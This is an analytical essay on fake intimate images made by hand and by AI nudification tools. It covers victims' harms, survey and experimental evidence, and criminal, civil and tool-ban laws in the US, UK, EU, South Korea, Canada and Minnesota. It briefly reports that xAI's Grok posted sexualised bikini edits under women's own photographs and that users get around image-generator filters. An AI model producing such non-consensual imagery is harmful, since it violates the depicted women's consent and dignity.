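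1. People trust photographs by default, in a way that they do not trust even an accurate drawing.
2. This trust depends on a background belief that anything that looks like a photograph probably came from a camera.
3. As realistic fakes become common, people will give up that belief.
4. People who seek out leaked intimate pictures want a feeling of closeness to the real person, which fades once they doubt that the picture is real.
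5. Such pictures will therefore become less attractive and less useful for blackmail, perhaps even when they are real.

Viola and Voto borrow an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who pointed out that a sketch of Mr. X in bed with Mrs. Y would be of little use to an extortionist. If people came to see photographs as they see sketches, a victim could shrug off a fake and might plausibly deny a real picture too. Viola and Voto call their position "qualified optimism" in the English version of their paper, *Designed to abuse?* (2023).

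The fourth step is the weakest. Someone who puts a colleague's photograph through a nudification app knows the result is fake. Visitors to MrDeepFakes also knew from the site's name that what they were seeing was fake. Viola and Voto exclude openly labelled fakes because they are interested in pictures passed off as real. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about leaked photographs, but it leaves out a large part of the demand for nudification apps.

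Their argument is stronger for blackmail, which often depends on what other people will believe. If Lincoln's friends had assumed that any nude picture of him was fake, the extortionist would have had less to threaten him with. A survivor told the legal scholar Danielle Citron that the body was not hers but other people thought they were seeing her naked, according to an article by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. That part of the injury should shrink if people stop believing such images are real.

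In 2024, five years after DeepNude, Australian victims still expected people not to believe them when they truthfully said that images were fake. This suggests that falsely denying a real picture would not work well either. Flynn and colleagues also cite experiments in which people went on relying on deepfakes after learning that they were fabricated. Warning labels do not always make people realize that a video is fake. In one experiment with AI-generated videos of a public figure, described in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), labels raised the share of people who spotted the fake from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Viola and Voto's prediction was about the long run, so this evidence does not refute it, but there is little sign of the change so far.

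Even if everyone learned to recognise fakes, some of the harm would remain. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that people blamed, judged and socially punished women even when they knew the content was fake. This is the most direct evidence that disbelief does not protect the victim, at least where a woman's reputation depends heavily on sexual modesty. Many of the women also thought legal action was too difficult or too risky, and chose to stay silent.

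Experiments with observers support the same conclusion. Everyone in the study by Eaton and colleagues knew that the picture was a deepfake, and they still rated the harm at about 4 out of 5. Labels did not make Kugler and Pace's participants judge sexual deepfakes less harshly, although they did for many non-sexual ones.

George likewise argues that knowing a deepfake is fake does little to repair the damage to someone's reputation. She is arguing for using defamation law, which requires such damage. In one of her examples, a woman called Lia lost her job after her employer saw a deepfake of her. George says this happened "despite the content being fake", but not whether the employer knew it was fake. If he did not, better public awareness might have saved Lia's job. George also quotes an opposing view from the writer Lilian Stolk, who thought that fakes of the actress Emma Watson would probably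 not hurt her reputation much, because everybody knows they are fake. Stolk may be right about a film star, but a youth worker in a small town cannot count on everybody knowing that a deepfake of them is fake.

Familiarity with fake images is therefore most likely to help with harms that depend on someone believing the picture is real, such as blackmail or an employer's mistake. It would do much less for someone like Poppy, one of the Australian victims, who felt violated and betrayed by pictures she knew were fake.

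### Harm per image and total harm

The total harm from fakes depends on how many people appear in them as well as how much each person suffers. If ten times as many people appeared in fakes and each suffered half as much, the total would be five times as large. The interviews and experiments are about individual pictures and give no clear reason to think that AI has made a typical one much worse or much milder. The surveys do not settle how many people are affected. According to Flynn and colleagues, over 14% of respondents in the 2019 survey of Britain, Australia and New Zealand had already experienced abuse involving altered sexual pictures, while 8% in the ten-country survey of 2023 said someone had made such a picture of them, but the two figures are not comparable.

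A survey that measures only victims' average distress can also make the problem look milder while the number of people in serious distress grows. Suppose people in a town used to make 100 fakes a year, 80 of which caused serious distress. With an app they make 1,000, but most are jokes between friends and 300 cause serious distress. The share of fakes that cause serious distress has fallen from 80% to 30%, but the number of people in serious distress has almost quadrupled.

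Total distress also depends on whether the people depicted find out. A thousand fakes that Grok posted under women's own photographs would probably cause far more distress than a thousand that only their makers saw, even if the pictures were identical.

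## Laws against making and sharing fake intimate images

The first laws against fake sexual photographs protected children, and lawmakers wrote them with manual fakes in mind. In 1994 the British Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978, which banned indecent photographs of children, to "pseudo-photographs". These are images that appear to be photographs, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still uses this category to explain which material a new offence about AI generators of child abuse images covers.

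This definition covers pictures made by any method, as long as they look like photographs. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), a man had taped together parts of two photographs. The English court held that an object so obviously made of two pictures did not appear to be a photograph, though a photocopy of it might, because copying would have hidden the join.

In 1996, the US Congress banned sexual images that appeared to show a minor, even an imaginary one, and separately banned "morphed" pictures, which are sexual images made by altering a picture of an identifiable child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on images of imaginary children because making them does not involve abusing a child. The Court did not rule on the ban on morphed pictures, which the challengers had not contested, but it remarked that these pictures affect the interests of real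 children.

Federal appeals courts have since upheld that ban in cases about composites. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had put the heads of six girls on the nude bodies of adult women. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), two girls won $300,000 from an Ohio lawyer who had made similar pictures from stock photographs, even though he made them as exhibits for his clients' defense.

The courts disagree about why the ban is constitutional. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), one appeals court thought that morphed pictures have some protection as speech, but upheld the conviction under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), another appeals court held that the pictures have no protection. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), the New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed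 the conviction of a camp photographer who had composites of girls' heads on adult bodies, because the state had charged him only with private possession.

### Civil claims by adults

Adults had no equivalent of these laws and mostly had to sue. The obvious claim was defamation, which requires a false statement that people would believe. In 1992 the *News of the World* printed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on near-naked bodies in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had used the actors' faces without permission. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the House of Lords ruled against the actors because an ordinary reader would have read the explanation. Labeling an image as fake can therefore defeat a defamation claim, even though labels do little to make people judge sexual deepfakes less harshly.

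Famous people could also sue over the commercial use of their likeness. In *Ali v. Playgirl* (1978), a federal court in New York ordered the magazine to stop distributing a recognisable drawing of Muhammad Ali nude in a boxing ring. That claim is of little use to a student whose classmate has made a fake image of her with no commercial purpose. The usual privacy claim over publishing private facts also fits poorly, because a fake reveals no facts. Anyone who sues also has to identify the maker and pay a lawyer.

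### Why "revenge porn" laws missed fakes

In the 2010s many governments passed laws against "revenge porn", mainly to stop people from publishing real pictures of former partners. Lawmakers usually worded them for camera images of the victim's own body, whereas a fake shows someone else's body or an invented one.

England's 2015 offence excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. Prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant intended to cause distress, which 5KBW, a London barristers' chambers, describes as an important factor in the low number of prosecutions. That requirement would be a serious obstacle to prosecuting people who share fakes, since they mostly say they do it for fun or as a joke. Virginia extended its law to fakes in 2019, and other American states followed.

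Canada's criminal law against sharing intimate images did not cover fake ones until 2026. In *R. v. Kapoor* (2025), a husband had used Snapchat to send a stranger a real photograph of his wife in a bra and pictures altered to show her with exposed breasts. The Criminal Code covered a "visual recording of a person" who was nude or exposing certain body parts. The breasts in the altered pictures were not his wife's, and the real photograph did not show hers exposed. The judge called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but ruled that it was not a crime, as CP24 reported in *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit a crime* (2025).

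Canada's justice minister told Parliament that judges cannot rewrite offences themselves, and that people were "using new technologies to commit old crimes" (speech on openparliament.ca). His description of the crime fits the view that AI nudification is an old wrong. But the law had not covered manually edited fakes either, because a Photoshopped nude would have failed the same test.

In 2017, a man commissioned a composite nude of an acquaintance. South Korean prosecutors charged him under an obscenity offence that covered objects such as drawings and films, but the Supreme Court held that a computer file was not such an object.

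### What the current laws cover

The newer laws cover fakes, either explicitly or through broad wording. They differ most on whether making a fake image is a crime even if nobody shares it.

| Law | Forbidden acts | Images | Consent, intent and harm | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing online, or threatening to | Nude or sexually explicit, and indistinguishable from a real picture | Published knowingly and without consent; harm intended or caused | 2 years |
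| England and Wales, creation offence | Making, or asking someone to make | Apparent photograph or film of an adult in an "intimate state" | Done intentionally, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
| England and Wales, sharing offences | Sharing, or threatening to | Real or apparent photograph or film of a person in an "intimate state" | As above for the basic offence; heavier penalty for some motives | 6 months, or 2 years for the more serious forms |
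| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Making and then publishing, or threatening this to coerce someone | Person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities | Done intentionally, without consent, and likely to cause serious harm | Each country must allow at least 1 year |
| South Korea | Making, sharing, possessing or viewing | Liable to cause sexual desire or shame | Against the person's will | 7 years, or 3 for possessing or viewing |
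| Canada | Sharing, or threatening to | Nude, nearly nude or sexually explicit, and likely to pass for a real recording | Knowing that the person would not consent, or being reckless about it | 10 years |

The figures in the table are for pictures of adults.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, calls fakes "digital forgeries" and defines them to include images made with software, AI or any other "technological means". Its criminal part covers only publishing these images or threatening to, so a person who makes one and keeps it commits no crime under the Act. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a legal critique, wrongly describes the criminal part as covering the creation of images.

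Prosecutors must also show that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. It is unclear how the second condition applies to an invented body. A porn performer's lawyer could argue that she never exposed the body in the fake because it doesn't exist, while a defendant could reply that she has sold pictures much like it. A performer whose real body appears in a manual composite has an even weaker case, because she counts as identifiable only if something like a distinctive birthmark is visible, and she has usually exposed that body commercially.

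If the picture shows a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to humiliate, harass or sexually gratify, and the maximum sentence is three years. This offense covers pictures that don't qualify as child pornography, which other federal laws cover. Threatening to publish a fake picture of an adult carries up to 18 months, while the same threat with a real picture carries up to two years. The difference is odd, because a victim who can't tell whether a picture exists has no less reason to be afraid. In England, prosecutors don't have to prove that the threatened picture exists, so the law covers the bluffs that some survey respondents admitted to.

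In England, the offence of creating fake intimate images comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law that summer, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 6, 2026. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the timing to the Grok controversy.

The offence does not require harm, a sexual motive or an intention to show anyone the picture, so it comes closest to the view that the wrong is the lack of consent. A court deciding whether the maker reasonably believed the other person consented must consider any steps the maker took to find out. Having a "reasonable excuse" is a defence, which the government must review within two years. Modifying a real photograph is exempt if the result shows nothing intimate that was not already visible, so brightening a real nude does not count as making a fake. Prosecutors must bring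 a charge within three years, and within six months of having enough evidence.

Asking for a fake is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked is in another country. The wording includes requests addressed to nobody in particular, such as those on 4chan. It also fits the older trade in Photoshop commissions.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 strengthened these laws. According to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, courts can now order an offender to delete intimate images and take down copies posted online. Ignoring the order is a crime. The Act also bans supplying nudification tools.

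The EU directive is a minimum standard that member states must write into their own laws by June 14, 2027. It mentions both image editing and AI. The offence requires making the picture accessible to the public, so sending it privately to one friend would probably not count. For real pictures, the directive covers a person's "intimate parts" as well as sexual activity, but for manipulated ones it mentions only "sexually explicit activities". It may therefore not cover a fake that shows a woman standing naked, which is the ordinary product of a nudification app. Countries can cover such images in their own laws.

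South Korea has the broadest law in the table. Its 2020 law made it a crime to edit or synthesise a sexual picture of someone, but only if the maker intended to distribute it. After a wave of Telegram cases in 2024, legislators removed that condition, raised the maximum sentence for making a fake from five years to seven, and made it a crime to possess or watch one. Someone who makes a fake of a colleague and shows it to nobody now faces up to seven years in prison in South Korea and six months in England, but no penalty under US federal law.

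### The first federal conviction

James Strahler, 37, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He had harassed several victims, including former partners, with calls, messages and posts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone.

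A judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The new law can account for only a small part of this, because it carries at most two years for publishing a fake of an adult. Grand jurors had also indicted him on two counts of cyberstalking and on a charge involving child abuse material, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*. He would probably have gone to prison even without the Act. It added a charge for publishing the fakes, which would matter more for someone who had committed no other crime.

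In June 2026 the government used the Act to seize the domains of a website that published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, including politicians, journalists and athletes. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, calls the pictures deepfakes but does not say how many were made with AI and how many by hand. The government did not need to know, because the Act covers fakes made with either kind of software. To issue the warrant, the judge had to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

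### The DEFIANCE Act and other civil remedies

The DEFIANCE Act would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue in federal court, but it has not become law. The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by December 2, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol in November to press for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

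Under the bill, a successful claimant could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the picture or turned 18, whichever was later, and could ask to use a pseudonym. Labelling the picture as fake would not protect the defendant, unlike in the case the *Neighbours* actors lost.

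It is less clear whether she could sue a man who made a fake only for himself. Semblen's summary includes anyone who "knowingly made" one. But the Senate's text, published by the U.S. Congress, refers to a person who "knowingly produced or possessed the intimate digital forgery with intent to disclose it". The last five words seem to apply to producing as well as possessing, so a maker who never meant to share the picture would not be liable. The bill also covers people who solicit and receive a fake, so someone who commissions one for private use could be liable even if someone who makes one for private use is not.

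A victim who wins damages can collect only what the defendant can pay, which may be very little if he is a student. In Australia a regulator can sue instead. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay a A$343,500 penalty for posting fake intimate images of well-known women on MrDeepFakes. The women did not have to fund the case, but such penalties go to the government.

### Three cases under five sets of laws

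Three cases help to show whether these laws depend on the tool. In each, the person depicted is an adult who has not consented.

- Private AI nude: a man runs a colleague's photograph through a nudification app, keeps the result on his phone and shows it to nobody.
- Shared manual nude: a woman's former partner uses Photoshop to make a convincing picture of her standing naked, then posts it publicly to humiliate her.
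- Shared AI bikini edit: a stranger gets a chatbot to put a woman in an ordinary, opaque bikini and posts the result under her original photograph.

| Law | Private AI nude | Shared manual nude | Shared AI bikini edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Take It Down Act | No crime | Crime | No crime |
| England and Wales | Crime | Crime, for both making and sharing | Probably no crime |
| EU minimum standard | No crime | Uncertain, because she is not engaged in sexual activity | No crime |
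| South Korea | Crime | Crime | Possibly a crime |
| Canada | No crime | Crime | Disputed |

These answers would be the same if the man with the colleague's photograph had used Photoshop, or if the former partner had used an app. All five definitions cover both methods, as they should under both the consent view and the old-wrong view.

The quality of a fake can still affect whether a crime has been committed, because the American and Canadian offences require a picture that could pass for real. Most manual fakes of the 1990s could not. If the former partner had pasted the woman's head onto a badly matched body, he might have committed no crime, but an unskilled person using a good app would have. As the apps improve, fewer unskilled fakers will escape liability because their pictures look unrealistic.

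It can be difficult to tell whether an edit that shows someone in a bikini is illegal. The American Act requires uncovered intimate parts or sexually explicit conduct. In England, a person is also in an intimate state if only underwear covers their breasts, buttocks or genitals, or if these are visible through transparent clothing, but the law exempts anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". This exception probably covers an opaque bikini, but it does not cover a transparent one. Much of what Grok posted in January 2026 was near this line, so whether an edit was a crime in England could depend on how transparent the fabric was.

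South Korean courts have more freedom, because they decide whether the picture could cause sexual desire or shame, without having to measure how much skin is visible. This test suits bikini edits, which can humiliate a woman without showing much, but it also makes it harder for people to know in advance what is illegal.

### "Nearly nude" pictures in Canada

The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) extended the sharing offence to realistic fakes of an identifiable person produced by "any electronic or mechanical means", AI software among them, and doubled the maximum penalty to ten years. The changes took effect on July 18, 2026, according to the timetable in the Department of Justice Canada's summary of the reforms, *Protecting Victims Act* (2026).

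The government's bill covered people shown as nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. In May, after the Grok episode, the House of Commons justice committee added "nearly nude". One supporter said the change would stop "a small technicality" from excluding pictures that the law was meant to cover. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the phrase lacked a specific enough definition, according to Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes*.

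Fortin had a point, because the phrase "nearly nude" matters more for fakes than for real photographs. A real photograph counts as an intimate image only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was taken and still has one. This excludes an ordinary picture of someone on a crowded beach. The definition of a fake has no such condition, so a court considering a fake beach picture must decide whether a bikini alone makes the woman "nearly nude". If it does, sharing the fake could be a crime even though sharing an identical real photograph would not be.

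The difference is reasonable because the woman on the beach chose to wear a bikini in public and the woman in the edit did not. But the same reading could also cover the AI picture of President Trump and his cabinet in bathing suits that xAI used to argue against Minnesota's law. A Canadian who shared that picture could rely on the defence that sharing it served the public good, but only after being charged.

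Senators then argued about whether the law should cover only realistic fakes. On June 16, Senator Paula Simons proposed deleting the requirement that a fake be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording". According to the record of the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs (2026), she cited a warning from the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund that a realistic fake might escape the law because of one impossible detail, such as a unicorn horn. She argued that it should not matter whether viewers are deceived, because the injury comes from sexualising someone without consent. The evidence that victims suffer even when people know a picture is fake supports her argument.

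Nathalie Levman, a Justice Department lawyer, replied that the offence is based on the idea that deepfakes harm people in the same way as real intimate images. Without the realism test, a court might apply the offence to satirical cartoons, which the Canadian constitution protects. She added that a fantastical setting makes no difference as long as the person looks real to a reasonable observer. This addresses the concern about a woman placed in outer space, but does not fully address the one about the horn, which would be part of her. Levman also said the law was intended to cover Grok's removal of women's clothes.

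The committee rejected the amendment. A narrower amendment could have covered any altered photograph of a real person, however absurd the result, while keeping the exemption for cartoons. This would be close to Claire Benn's distinction between a picture that merely resembles someone and one made from a photograph of that person.

### The First Amendment

American lawmakers have less freedom to restrict fake nudes than British or Korean ones, because the First Amendment protects most expression, including much that is false or cruel. A law against fake nudes restricts images based on their content, so a court is likely to apply strict scrutiny unless it treats such fakes as unprotected speech.

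The government's case is strongest when someone has shared the picture. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Minnesota's court applied strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020) and found the law narrow enough to survive. But these courts relied heavily on privacy, and a fake nude reveals nothing private. Kugler and Pace's argument that the public sees the harms of real and fake images as alike may help justify laws against fakes, but a judge could reasonably want more than survey evidence.

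A second line of cases concerns falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices thought falsity alone did not justify punishment. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court protected a crude sexual parody of a preacher that no reader could have taken as fact. A convincing fake nude that injures a private person is easier to punish than either, because it resembles defamation, which the law has long restricted, and contributes little to public debate.

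The Take It Down Act fits these cases fairly well, since it requires realism and harm and excludes matters of public concern. A realism test like the one Simons wanted to remove in Canada may keep courts from striking down the American law. But because of that test, the Act does not help a woman when the fake of her is obvious. Strahler pleaded guilty, so his conviction did not test the Act, and no appeals court seems to have ruled yet on applying it to a fake of an adult.

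Making a fake intimate image without sharing it is harder to punish because most of the harms the government cites to justify these laws have not happened. Nobody else has seen the picture, so it has not damaged the woman's reputation, and she may not know that it exists. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. It later allowed states to punish possession of child pornography, mainly to eliminate a market that depends on abusing real children. That reason does not apply to a fake image of an adult.

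A recent case suggests that making a picture may have less protection than keeping one. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin, relying on *Stanley*, dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI images of invented children at home, but let charges of producing and distributing such images proceed. The government appealed the dismissal. The ruling would not settle the law on fake nudes of adults, because most nudes are not legally obscene and so have more protection than the images in that case.

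Texas nonetheless made it a crime in 2023 to produce or distribute a sexual deepfake video without the consent of the person depicted. A prosecutor defending such a law could argue that a fake of a colleague involves a real person, unlike a picture of an invented child. *Boland* supports this argument, because the lawyer in that case had to pay damages even though he had hardly circulated his pictures. But he had shown them in court, and they depicted children. *Zidel* also involved real children, and the photographer won because the state had charged him only with possession. A man who makes a fake of an adult and shows it to nobody would have at least as strong an argument as he did.

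## Laws against the tools

Laws against making and sharing fakes apply whether the image was made with Photoshop or a nudification app, but tool bans cover only the apps. In 2026 the EU, the UK and Minnesota all passed laws against supplying nudification software. None of them had passed similar laws against image editors in the decades when people used those to make fake nudes.

### Why nobody banned Photoshop

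Only a small share of the people who used image editors made fake nudes, and the companies behind the software could do little about those who did. For most of its history, Photoshop ran on customers' own computers, so its maker, Adobe, never saw their pictures. Adobe also had no undressing feature to remove, because the functions that put a woman's head on a porn performer's body were also used for ordinary edits, such as replacing closed eyes in a wedding photograph.

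Editing software could still block some uses. Since 2003, Photoshop has included code from a group of central banks that recognises scanned banknotes and stops the user from editing them. But every genuine banknote carries the same printed pattern, and nothing comparable marks a nude image made without the subject's consent. Blocking all nudity would have made the software useless to many artists and medical illustrators.

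A nudification service receives the photograph, generates the picture and can inspect the result before anyone sees it. It also has far more abuse to prevent than an image editor does. Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 a year, including the value of the lawful work it blocks. Stopping 20 fakes in an image editor would then cost $25,000 each, while stopping a million on an AI service would cost 50 cents each. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can consider manual and AI fakes equally wrong and still want to regulate only the AI tool.

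### One use or many

American copyright law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers were using its home video recorder to copy films. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that companies that had promoted their file-sharing software for piracy could be liable even if the software had lawful uses.

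Photoshop resembles the video recorder, while a dedicated nudification tool is closer to Grokster's software, and often worse, since it may have no other use. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes testimony that such tools are advertised with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want."

A general-purpose tool is a harder case when its maker does not promote abuse but could easily prevent much of it. In a footnote to *Grokster*, the Court said that failing to add a filter would not be enough for liability if the product had substantial lawful uses. The EU has taken the opposite approach to AI-generated nudes.

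### The EU ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more prohibitions, which have applied since December 2, 2026. The first prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

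The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained neither ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital-rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing Article 5.

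Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posed nude for a photographer has therefore not agreed to an app generating a nude image of her. A dedicated tool could in theory stay on the market, but only with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. None of the twenty sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in 2024 checked whether that person had consented.

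The EU ban covers images of genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these, so it would not have covered most of the bikini pictures Grok made in January 2026. The person's face, body or voice must also look or sound realistic, but the setting need not, so a believable nude on the moon is covered. Because the ban excludes "physically impossible" bodies, adding a unicorn horn, a possibility that worried Canadian senators, might be a way around it.

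The rule on users applies only to a "deployer" who uses the system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so it covers a business that sells custom fakes but not a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate for his own amusement. Whether the student has committed an offence therefore depends on national criminal law.

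For suppliers, there are two ways to break the rule:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second is the duty on providers of general-purpose tools to reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct any misuse that they observe or that people report. The regulation suggests removing certain pictures from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and providing a way to report abuse. A provider would not break the rule if its well-protected chatbot produced one nude image by accident.

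The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million, but a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000, a rather mild penalty for a company whose only product is illegal.

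National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The AI Office has sole responsibility for a system when the same company or group also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. Grok meets both conditions. National regulators handle small nudification sites that run on someone else's model. Germany's regulator, the Federal Network Agency, has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

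On the first day of the ban, the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these tools off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made the requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU as the ban took effect.

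### How good the safeguards have to be

The regulation sets no minimum share of attempts that a safeguard must stop. Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while the explanatory text at the start of the regulation accepts state-of-the-art measures that either prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would probably meet the "sufficiently reduce" standard, but it would let through 10,000 of every million attempts, which few people would call reliable prevention.

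Before legislators settled the wording, AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported a ban but asked them to define clearly when it would cover an image editor. It wanted the ban to apply only to systems whose providers had neither adequate safeguards nor a working response to misuse. The final text is stricter, because a provider seems to need both to avoid the ban.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, but it is taking comments on them until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the bans took effect. Until it finishes them, companies have to judge for themselves what is adequate.

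The standard has to be somewhat vague. Köver notes that users can get around the filters at OpenAI and Google, so a rule that demanded perfect safeguards would outlaw almost every image generator. A fixed list of required filters would soon be out of date. But the Commission could make the standard more predictable by specifying which requests a regulator should test, how often, and what rate of failure is too high.

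Another gap concerns pages that only link to the tools. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. Such a page invites people to abuse a particular woman but does not generate anything. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these pages.

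### The UK offence

The British law creates a criminal offence, whereas the EU's relies on fines. According to the UK government's summary of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the offence applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool or service for producing fake intimate images. It also covers tools that only "facilitate" making them.

Parliament is unlikely to have meant those words to cover Photoshop, although read literally they would, because Photoshop can facilitate a fake nude. Kingsley Napley describes the offence, in section 99 of the Act, as supplying AI tools "for the purpose of" creating such images, and says it targets software designed to strip clothes from pictures. The Act's parallel offence for generators of child abuse images covers only things "made or adapted for use" in creating them. If courts read the adult offence in the same way, it would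 not cover an ordinary image editor, and it probably would not cover a chatbot that somebody misuses.

People who test AI systems for safety may have to handle the forbidden software, so they need some protection from such laws. According to the UK government's factsheet, the Act provides defences for the regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies in the case of child abuse image generators, and ministers can authorise other organisations to possess the software for testing.

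The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but the tool offence did not come into force that day. Ministers are bringing the Act's provisions into force in stages, according to the law firm DWF, and the defence firm Lawtons lists the offence as still "to be included" in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. An operator cannot be guilty of the tool offence for anything done before it comes into force.

The Act will bring general-purpose chatbots under a different part of British law, the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Those rules require services to manage the risk of illegal content, so a chatbot company with poor safeguards is more likely to face enforcement by Ofcom than criminal prosecution.

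### Minnesota, California and Australia

Minnesota's ban is stricter than the EU's because a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good safeguards. The law also forbids advertising nudification services, according to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026).

Minnesota's exemption for tools that need the user's technical or artistic skill is unclear when a program combines manual editing with AI generation. One version of the bill, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606*, required "individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator". This describes a person working with brushes and layers in Photoshop. But since 2023 Photoshop has also had a feature that fills a selected area with AI-generated content, and using it takes little skill. The exemption could therefore cover only some of the program's features.

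The definition of an intimate part is also broad, because the legislature borrowed it from the state's sexual assault law. That definition includes the inner thigh and any human breast, which is sensible for cases of unwanted touching. In a law about pictures, it means a bikini edit can count as nudification, and it gives some weight to xAI's objection about bare-chested men.

At a hearing in February, three women told legislators that a trusted friend had made fakes of all of them. One said he had also targeted more than 80 other women. We would expect to see more offenders like him if cheap tools let one person target many, though a single case cannot show a trend. The bill passed with one vote against.

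xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. It told the court that it would have to limit Grok in Minnesota, and that users would lose satirical images and restored or animated family photographs, according to MPR News. The state answered that only the users had free-speech rights at stake, and that xAI stood to lose nothing but money, which it could avoid by adjusting its tool.

District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, reasoning that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). By then xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026). The appeals court then put the law on hold in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals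 Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether the judges think the law violates the First Amendment.

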